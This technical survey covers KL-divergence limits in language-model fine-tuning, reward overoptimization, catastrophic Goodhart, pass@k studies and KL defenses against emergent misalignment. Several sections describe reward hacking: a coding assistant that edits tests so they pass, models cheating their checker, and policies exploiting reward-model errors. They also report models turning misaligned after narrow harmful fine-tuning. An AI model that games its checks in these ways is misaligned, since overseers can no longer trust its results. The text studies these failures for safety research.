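$$\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{s(r-\mu)}\right] \le \frac{\sigma^2 s^2}{2} \quad \text{for every number } s,$$

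which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Subtracting $\mu$ from both sides of the earlier inequality and putting $s = 1/\lambda$, we get

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mu \le \lambda K + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda},$$

where $K$ is the KL budget. This holds for every $\lambda$, so we can pick the one that makes the right side smallest, $\lambda = \sigma/\sqrt{2K}$. The result is

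$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mu \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that the reward gain in RLHF grows at most with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, a pattern experimenters had already noticed. If the reference policy's rewards are normally distributed, a KL budget of 2 nats allows a gain of at most 2 standard deviations, and doubling that limit to 4 takes 8 nats.

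If rewards under the reference policy follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the limit can be reached exactly. Multiplying the curve by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and renormalizing moves it up by $\sigma^2/\lambda$ without changing its width, and the KL divergence from the reference is $\sigma^2/(2\lambda^2)$ nats. With $\lambda = \sigma/2$, the average reward rises by $2\sigma$ for a KL divergence of 2 nats.

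Mroueh points out that no training algorithm can exceed this limit. A different reference policy can raise it, because the limit depends on $\sigma$, which measures how much reward varies across the reference's own responses. If those responses are all equally good, the model has nothing to gain at any budget. If the reference produces outstanding responses somewhat more often than a bell curve would, the limit can gain an extra term proportional to $K$, which exceeds the square-root term when $K$ is large enough.

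The bound limits harm as well as benefit. If $r$ measures harm and is sub-Gaussian under the reference, a policy within a budget of 2 nats can raise expected harm by at most $2\sigma$. For a reward between 0 and $R$, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit of $R\sqrt{K/2}$, which follows from Pinsker's inequality.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ responses from the reference policy, raises the reward without any training.

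To find its KL divergence, rank all possible responses by reward, so that a single random response has a rank $u$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ has rank below $u$ only if all $n$ responses do, which happens with probability $u^n$. Its density is therefore $n u^{n-1}$. The reference's density is 1 everywhere, so $n u^{n-1}$ is also the density ratio, and the divergence is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

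Researchers long treated this formula as exact. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that it is an upper bound, and Mroueh proves the same under more realistic assumptions. The calculation assumes that no two responses tie. If the model gives the same answer every time, the divergence is zero however large $n$ is.

The table compares the square-root limit at each of these divergences with the actual gain when rewards follow a bell curve.

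| $n$ | KL divergence at most (nats) | Largest possible gain | Actual gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.68σ | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69σ | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44σ | 3.24σ |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 4.05σ | 3.85σ |

With $n = 100$, best-of-$n$ achieves 93% of the highest reward any method could reach at the same KL divergence. Its density ratio also never exceeds 100, whereas the ideal policy $\pi_\lambda$ has an unbounded ratio when rewards are normally distributed, because $e^{r/\lambda}$ has no upper limit.

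### The exact gain, and how close training comes

Real rewards don't follow a bell curve exactly, so the square-root limit may be well above what is possible. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the exact gain. Taking logarithms in the formula for $\pi_\lambda$ gives

$$r(y) = \lambda \ln \frac{\pi_\lambda(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \lambda \ln Z.$$

Average this under $\pi_\lambda$, average it again under $\pi_0$, and subtract. The $\ln Z$ terms cancel and leave

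$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] = \lambda\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\lambda \,\|\, \pi_0) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\lambda)\right].$$

The sum in brackets is the *Jeffreys divergence*, which adds the KL divergences in both orders. In the coding example with $\lambda = 0.91$, these divergences are 0.19 and 0.22 nats. Their sum times 0.91 is 0.37, which equals the rise from 0.30 to 0.67.

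This formula seems to require the trained policy, but the same gain is also a covariance under the reference policy alone:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(r,\; \frac{e^{r/\lambda}}{Z}\right).$$

A developer can therefore estimate the benefit cap before training. They sample responses from the reference model, score them, and compute the average score, weighting each response by $e^{r/\lambda}$. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' experiments, about 1,000 responses per prompt were usually enough. More are needed when $\lambda$ is small, because a few high-scoring responses then get nearly all the weight.

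They compared this limit with best-of-$n$ and three training methods. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. GRPO is a variant that compares each response with others to the same prompt. DPO trains directly on the human comparisons, without a reward model. One task was to make Zephyr-7B respond safely to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and the other was to make Pythia-1B write better summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives each method's highest gain in reward over the tested range of KL, using the best run of each training method.

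| Method | Zephyr-7B, safety (up to 9.14 nats) | Pythia-1B, summaries (up to 7.96 nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-$n$ | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.214 |
| DPO | 1.690 | 0.218 |

Best-of-$n$ came within 2% of the limit on both tasks, while the training methods fell 23% to 45% short. So the trained models could have gained much more reward without a larger KL budget. But at the top of the range, best-of-$n$ needed nearly 10,000 responses per prompt, which is far too much computation for ordinary use.

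The close agreement at the top of the range is partly a result of the estimation method. The estimated limit comes from reweighting 10,000 sampled responses, so it can't exceed the score of the best one, and best-of-10,000 also returns the best of 10,000 samples. The true limit at 9 nats could be higher. The number of samples matters less in the middle of the range, where estimates from 1,000 and 10,000 samples nearly coincide.

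### When the reward model is wrong

Those comparisons scored each policy with the reward that most of the methods had optimized. In practice that reward is a proxy, so optimizing it uses some of the KL budget to exploit its errors.

In a mild case, the proxy is the true reward plus independent random noise, and both are normally distributed. Reweighting then raises the true reward and the noise together. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward and $\rho$ is its correlation with the proxy, the true reward rises by $\rho\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. If the noise has twice the standard deviation of the true reward, $\rho$ is about 0.45, and a KL budget of 8 nats raises the true reward by 1.8 standard deviations instead of the 4 that the cap allows. Even so, more optimization never lowers the true reward in this case.

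The coding assistant behaves differently because the proxy's largest error is on one particular action, editing the test. Here are the results of optimizing the proxy at different prices per nat:

| $\lambda$ | KL (nats) | Proxy return | True return | Benefit cap at that KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
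| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 1.17 | 0.96 | −0.30 | 1.00 |
| Close to 0 | 2.30 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The true return peaks at about 0.39 nats and then collapses, although the cap keeps rising to 1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show why the collapse can be so fast. If a response's proxy reward is too high, the error multiplies that response's weight by $e^{\text{error}/\lambda}$. An error of one point multiplies the weight by 2.7 at $\lambda = 1$ and by about 22,000 at $\lambda = 0.1$.

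They also show that ordinary training can leave such errors in place. Suppose people compare answers that use web search only with each other, and answers from memory only with each other. Adding 10 points to every answer that uses search doesn't change the predicted preference in any of these comparisons, so the reward model fits the data equally well with or without this error. Averaging several reward models reduces their independent mistakes, but not the mistakes they share.

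Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this rise and fall carefully. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that these curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

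The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the damage from overoptimization. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data with $n$ up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted scores up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats).

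In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. Changes unrelated to reward, such as preferring one synonym to another, also increase a policy's KL from the reference. Two methods can therefore reach the same KL with very different amounts of optimization. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

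*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods like DPO, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. These methods have no separate reward model to exploit, so overoptimization evidently doesn't require an explicit proxy.

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of human data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the reward model learns from $M$ comparisons, the true gain grows roughly like

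$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\, K\}}.$$

With $M$ comparisons, raising the KL budget beyond about $\ln M$ nats adds no reward. The proof treats responses as having independent rewards, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $2M$ draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ is, on average, at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2M)}$ above the mean. By this formula, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 24%.

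Real reward models generalize from one response to another, so the proof alone doesn't show what happens in practice. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and three smaller proxies, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew very slowly with the data, as predicted. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the data rule out fast growth but don't clearly favour the square root for that model.

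### How likely can a disaster become?

Average reward isn't the only thing a KL budget is supposed to control. Suppose the reference policy does something disastrous with probability $p_0$, and the new policy does it with probability $p$. The cheapest way to raise the probability is to leave all other behaviour in its old proportions, which costs

$$p \ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$$

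nats. For $p_0$ equal to one in a million, a budget of one nat allows $p$ to reach about 9.5%, a density ratio of 95,000. A ratio limit of $e \approx 2.7$, which also guarantees a KL divergence of at most one nat, would allow fewer than three disasters per million tries.

More generally, $p$ can't exceed $(K + \ln 2)/\ln(1/p_0)$. Making the disaster rarer under the reference policy helps, but only through the logarithm of $p_0$. Reducing $p_0$ from one in a million to one in a trillion lowers the probability permitted at one nat from 9.5% to about 4.3%.

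A limit of 100 on the density ratio implies a KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats, so it makes sense to compare the two directly:

| | Density ratio at most 100 | KL divergence at most 4.6 nats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest gain when rewards follow a bell curve | 2.7σ | 3.0σ |
| Highest probability of a one-in-a-million disaster | 1 in 10,000 | 38% |
| Highest probability of a one-in-100,000 discovery | 1 in 1,000 | 46% |

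For ordinary improvements spread over many responses, the KL budget allows only slightly more benefit but removes nearly all protection against rare disasters. For a rare discovery, the cap on benefit rises as sharply as the risk. A KL budget that allows rare breakthroughs therefore doesn't, by itself, rule out equally rare catastrophes.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

With some rewards, a KL budget sets no cap on the average at all. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the reward model's error. They call a quantity *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that

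$$e^{sx} \Pr(X > x) \to \infty \quad \text{for every } s > 0.$$

The sizes of earthquakes and financial losses often look like this. Bell curves don't.

Their first theorem is that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy within the budget has an average proxy reward above the target.

The proof builds such a policy. Choose a high threshold $x$ and scale up all outcomes above it until they have total probability $c/x$, for some constant $c$. Each of these outcomes is worth more than $x$, so together they add at least about $c$ to the average. The cost is at most about

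$$\frac{c}{x} \ln \frac{1}{\Pr(X > x)}.$$

For a heavy-tailed quantity, the logarithm grows more slowly than $x$, so the cost shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

Suppose the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, for $x$ above 1, and that it dominates the proxy reward whenever it is large. Errors above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a million. A policy that raises this to 1% increases the average proxy reward by about 20 and uses 0.08 nats of the KL budget. The policy could instead raise the probability of errors above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. This also increases the average by about 20 but uses only 0.00015 nats. With a threshold of a billion, a gain of 2,000 uses less than 0.00003 nats. Such a policy behaves like the reference model almost all the time and very rarely produces a response that the reward model overrates enormously.

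When rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same trick requires more KL divergence as the threshold rises. Raising the average reward by one point takes about 5 nats with a threshold of 10 and about 10 nats with a threshold of 20. Reweighting all responses by $e^{r/\lambda}$ would achieve the same gain with half a nat.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if a reward is light-tailed (here, not heavy-tailed), limiting the KL divergence limits the reward's average, which approaches the reference policy's average as the divergence goes to zero. So if $V$ is light-tailed and $X$ is heavy-tailed, a sequence of policies can drive the proxy reward to infinity while the true reward ends up no better than before training. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result also applies to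 language models that write one token at a time, because suitable token probabilities can produce any distribution over complete responses that the reference model could write.

The theorem for light tails also implies that a finite KL budget caps the true reward whenever the true reward is light-tailed, even with a perfect reward model. The proof doesn't require the reward to be normally distributed, because the inequality behind the square-root limit holds for any reward as long as the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ is finite for at least one $\lambda$.

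The theorem shows only that the bad policies exist, so a heavy-tailed error doesn't make the disaster inevitable. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds, but they think a fixed KL cap would probably lead to the disaster. In their toy model, an agent can change the quality of its honest work, how often it exploits the reward model and how extreme each exploit is. Making the exploits more extreme raises the proxy reward a lot while using very few nats. Once the proxy reward is large, the agent can save nats with the least loss of proxy reward by giving up on quality.

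Limiting the Rényi divergence of order above 1, which penalizes large density ratios more than KL does, can prevent this. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that such a limit keeps the proxy gain finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts both looked close to a bell curve. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor stand-in for a real reference policy.

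Sampling can't reveal events much rarer than one in the number of samples, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable under Llama that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. If rewards were normally distributed, 13 nats could raise the average by 5 standard deviations.

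This is decent evidence that those two reward models don't cause catastrophic Goodhart, but weaker evidence about reward models in general. The search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. The experiment also measured the tails of the reward rather than the tails of the error, which are usually similar but can differ.

Light tails also aren't enough to make a proxy safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty goes to zero. With independence, the factor $e^{(V+X)/\lambda}$ splits into one factor for $V$ and one for $X$, so the policy raises $V$ just as much as if it were optimizing $V$ alone at the same $\lambda$. (Strictly, both tails have to fall faster than every exponential, as a bell curve's do. With an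 exponential tail, the objective has no finite maximum once $\lambda$ is small enough.)

Independence is a strong assumption, and slightly weaker ones fail. Suppose the true reward follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model makes large errors on mediocre responses, those with a true reward between −1 and 1, but none on the rest. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet the responses with the highest proxy scores are almost all mediocre ones with lucky errors, so selecting for very high scores never pushes the average true reward far above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because among mediocre responses the better ones still have an advantage.)

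They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall even though reward models seem to have light tails. The coding assistant is a small example of this. Its rewards are bounded, so heavy tails can't be the cause, but its true return still falls to −1 because the proxy overrates the worst action the most.

### When the true reward is heavy-tailed

The theorem on heavy tails also applies to a true reward that is itself heavy-tailed, because it doesn't depend on whether the extreme values are errors. Kwa and colleagues mention the example of a stock-trading agent. Its reward should be its profit, and financial returns are known to have heavy tails.

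Suppose a trading system's daily loss exceeds $x$ thousand dollars with probability $1/x^2$, for $x$ above 1, so it loses \$2,000 a day on average before counting its gains. By the same arithmetic as before, a policy within 0.00015 nats of this system could lose an extra \$20,000 a day on average, and one within 0.00003 nats could lose an extra \$2 million. If the gains have the same distribution, the same budgets allow equally large extra gains. The KL budget caps neither the harm nor the benefit, whereas a density-ratio limit of 2 would cap both the average loss and the average gain at \$4,000 a day.

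Even with no cap on profit, an agent would have to find the trades that lead to extreme profits, so its profit may be limited in practice. Clipping the reward to a fixed range would make its tails light again, but the agent would then have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

Real losses have a ceiling, such as the firm's entire capital, so the bound for rewards in a fixed range applies. If the firm has \$1 billion, a budget of 0.02 nats guarantees only that the average loss rises by at most \$100 million.

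## What language models gain and lose when the KL penalty is changed

In theory, weakening a KL penalty allows more benefit and more harm. Developers of reasoning models now use very small penalties or none. Their training runs show what happens in practice, although developers measure the benefits far better than the harms.

### Rewards that a program can check

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model of RLHF with a program. For math problems, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for coding problems, it runs the submitted code against tests. A correct response usually earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, whatever reasoning led to it.

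*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, starting from a model that had not been fine-tuned on worked solutions. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for these tasks because large-scale training tends to exploit their errors.

A program that checks a model's output leaves fewer errors to exploit, so there is less reason to keep the policy near a reference. Some of the models in *Countdown-Code* still learned to cheat their checker, however. A model that learns to reason at length also has to write very differently from before, and a KL penalty applies to every difference, useful or not.

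The KL penalty for a useful change is small at the coefficients developers use. A policy that always solves a problem the reference solves one time in a million must diverge from the reference by 13.8 nats. At $\lambda = 0.001$ per nat, the penalty is 0.014, compared with a reward of 1 for the correct answer. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty would be 1.38, and the best policy would solve the problem only about 2% of the time.

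Changes of wording can cost much more. If a 10,000-token solution drifts from the reference by 0.05 nats per token, the total is 500 nats, and even $\lambda = 0.001$ charges 0.5 for it. (Software that averages the divergence over tokens, instead of adding it up, charges far less.)

### The coefficients that developers publish

Two other reports give their full settings. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a trillion-parameter model from Ant Group and several universities.

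| Model | KL coefficient | Reference policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | 0.001 | Replaced by the current policy every 400 steps |
| NVIDIA's 1.5B model (2025) | 0.0001 | Replaced when progress stalls or reverses |
| Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, first stage (2026) | 0.0001 | Replaced by the current policy every 400 steps |
| Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, later stages (2026) | 0 | None |

DeepSeek trained for 10,400 steps and used 26 reference policies, so the KL penalty soon stopped tying the new model directly to the original one. If each round of training reached its optimum, a result in *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) implies that the 26 rounds would be equivalent to a single round against the original model with a KL coefficient of about 0.00004.

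The developers who keep a penalty mostly do so for stability. When Tang and colleagues removed it from the first stage of training a smaller, 104-billion-parameter model, training collapsed. The software that generated responses and the software that updated the model computed slightly different probabilities, the gap kept growing, and the reward crashed. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) also reports unstable training without a penalty when the responses come from an outdated copy of the model. However, larger penalty coefficients lowered the scores.

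The reports disagree about when a KL penalty helps. According to Liu and colleagues, the case for dropping it often applies to models that have had no fine-tuning, while a model that can already reason step by step benefits from keeping it. Tang and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the penalty while training a raw base model and dropping it once they had a model that reasoned well, arguing that it would "unnecessarily restrict further exploration". Accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose from 84.2% after the first stage to 92.5% after the second, but they also changed the starting model and the loss function, so the rise doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the penalty.

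A published coefficient does not fully specify the penalty. Training software estimates the KL divergence from samples, and it can either subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the training loss. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, one common estimator gave stable training when added to the loss, but caused partial or complete collapse at every coefficient tested when subtracted from the reward.

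### Pass@k and the base model

If so weak a penalty hardly restricts the policy, training might be expected to take a model well beyond its starting point, which researchers call the base model. Whether it does is a matter of dispute, and most of the evidence uses a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, then

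$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. The trained model succeeds more often on a single attempt, with average pass@1 rising from 16% to 45%, but it solves fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each, with average pass@256 falling from nearly 100% to 50%.

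Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. They compared publicly available RLVR models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with their base models. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each ($k = 1$), but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at $k = 128$.

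A model with many attempts can guess the right number by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest questions that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had solved 25 of these questions, and at least one of its solutions was sound for 24 of them, so luck explains little of the result there.

They also trained models themselves, with no KL penalty. Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 was about the same as without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower. This is only one comparison, but the result is surprising because one might expect a penalty for leaving the base model to preserve the base model's range.

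*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) counted the problems that models gain or lose the ability to solve. The problems covered mathematics, science, coding, factual questions and logic puzzles, and in most comparisons each model had between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem.

| Trained model | Both solve | Only the trained model | Only the base model | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
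| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Chance alone would move some borderline problems between the middle columns, but it would produce about as many gains as losses. Here the losses exceed the gains for every model. The totals are small, though, and the two 14-billion-parameter models could still solve 99% of the problems their base models could.

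The gains in reliability were much larger. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised the share of questions the model answered correctly on one attempt from 12% to 96%. The base model could reach 100%, but only with 2,048 attempts. That is a large benefit for anyone who pays for each attempt, even if training doesn't let the model solve any new problems.

Wu and colleagues also trained one base model in two ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, maintained or increased the number of solvable problems on all six benchmarks. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty, reduced that number on four. On Minerva, DAPO was ahead with one attempt (41% against 36%) but behind with 256 attempts (55% against 67%).

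### ProRL and longer training

NVIDIA's researchers answered that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and had concentrated on areas where the base models were already well trained. Their method, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), combines a small KL penalty with resets of the reference policy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) explains that without these resets, training stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL divergence comes to dominate the objective.

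Liu and colleagues trained a language model on about 136,000 problems in eight successive runs. When the first run went on too long, scores on competitive programming suddenly dropped. They then made the current policy the new reference, reset the optimizer and resumed training, and the scores recovered. They repeated this whenever results fell or stopped improving. Average gains over the starting model were 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

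Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets and got no credit for them. The effect of the resets is also hard to isolate, because each one cleared the optimizer too, and some coincided with new training data or a changed reward.

Wu and colleagues' counts partly support each side. The later ProRL model lost more than three times as many problems as it gained. But 39 of its 48 gains were outside mathematics, and the earlier ProRL model was still ahead on three families of puzzles at the largest number of attempts tested. Long training can evidently make some new problems solvable while making a larger number of previously solvable ones unsolvable in practice.

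### What the 2026 studies add

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 is compatible with real gains. Training typically samples about eight responses per problem. A problem with even one success in eight probably already has a pass@256 near 1, so further training on it can't raise that score, though it can still narrow the range of the model's answers. (They overstate this slightly. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time will sometimes show a success in eight tries, and its pass@256 is only 92%.)

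In their own training run, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They then trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, so updates could only make those answers less likely. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The drop in pass@256 therefore comes at least partly from the choice of training problems, which developers can change.

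Many of the reported crossovers may also be noise. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, developed a statistical test that requires clear evidence that the trained model leads with few attempts and trails with more. Among nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response, only one passed, and only narrowly. It failed after a correction for multiple tests. Token limits also distort the comparison, because base models tend to write longer responses. At 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for its trained version.

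Yang then used a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new competition problems. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models, including one from the ProRL project, did fall behind their base model, somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss. Yang separately trained a small model with GRPO in four ways, one with a weak KL penalty. All four versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096, while a version trained on worked solutions stayed ahead throughout.

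The losses come from a small minority of problems. The base model solved each of two 2024 AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. On average, training helped with hard problems, but on 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. It usually failed to recover even when Yang started it off with up to 4,096 tokens of correct reasoning.

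At the largest scale, Tang and colleagues describe an early phase in which the model learns to solve new problems, followed by a long phase in which it becomes more reliable at solving them. Most of the other evidence comes from models at least thirty times smaller, so it may not apply at that scale.

### Three possible causes of a ceiling

A trained model can fail to go beyond its base model because the KL penalty for changing outweighs the reward gained, because the base model almost never produces a good answer to learn from, or because the developers run out of computing power. Each cause needs a different remedy.

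The KL penalty can't be the main cause in these experiments, because the pattern also appears in runs without it. Even with a penalty coefficient of 0.001, a solution that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy is still worth learning. A large accumulated divergence can still slow training, which reference resets address.

Failure to sample good answers is a more serious obstacle. GRPO trains a model by comparing its responses to the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem when every response fails. If a model solves a problem one time in 10,000 and training draws 16 responses per visit, only about one visit in 625 will include a success. The best policy under the objective might solve the problem every time, but training could still never find that policy.

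Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove how much this costs. They define the base model's *coverage coefficient* as the largest density ratio that the best KL-regularized policy, $\pi_\lambda$, needs:

$$C = \max_{y} \frac{\pi_\lambda(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

A good base model has a low $C$, because it already gives the best responses a reasonable probability. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, then in the worst case any algorithm that explores by sampling from the model must draw at least about

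$$\min\left\{C,\; e^{R/\lambda}\right\}$$

responses. With $R = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the second term is about 22,000. With $\lambda = 0.001$ it is astronomically large, so the base model's coverage sets the cost. A weak penalty permits policies far from the reference without making them any easier to find.

Poor coverage increases the computation required, not the amount of feedback. Foster and colleagues study policies described by $d$ numerical features. For these policies, an earlier algorithm needs only about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ checked answers to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best objective value, however poor the coverage. The computational difficulty is in deciding which answers to check. Foster and colleagues' algorithm also needs few checked answers, and its running time grows only polynomially with $C$.

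Exploring step by step can reduce the number of attempts needed. If a proof has ten steps and the base model gets each step right one time in four, it writes the whole proof correctly about once in a million attempts. An algorithm that can identify good steps needs only a handful of tries at each one. Foster and colleagues prove a result of this kind under extra assumptions, using coverage of single tokens instead of coverage of whole responses.

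Training on better examples also overcomes poor coverage. In Yue and colleagues' tests, a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning beat its base model at every value of $k$. The stronger model supplied answers that the base model would rarely have produced.

The effect of computing power is the hardest of the three to isolate, because enough samples would eventually make up for poor coverage. When Yue and colleagues increased the number of responses per problem from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still eventually outperformed the trained one. Chen and colleagues found that more training steps on the same problems can make results worse. Extra computing power seems to help most when it is used to find new solutions.

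None of the three causes explains why models lose the ability to solve some problems. Yang's results suggest that this loss is a side effect of training, which can strengthen a wrong line of reasoning along with many right ones.

### A KL penalty toward a safe model

The experiments so far measure only benefits. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a KL penalty prevents *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to misbehave in unrelated areas. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm when asked an everyday question about lifestyle. This matters to companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because a customer could cause it by accident.

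Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, about code, law, medicine and security. Some runs included a KL penalty toward the original, safe model. Another language model then judged the answers to general questions and to questions from the training topic. These are the results for medicine at different coefficients:

| KL coefficient | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
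| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| 0.01 | 15.38% | 53.43% |
| 0.03 | 10.25% | 52.53% |
| 0.1 | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| 0.3 | 0.00% | 6.60% |
| 1.0 | 0.00% | 0.79% |

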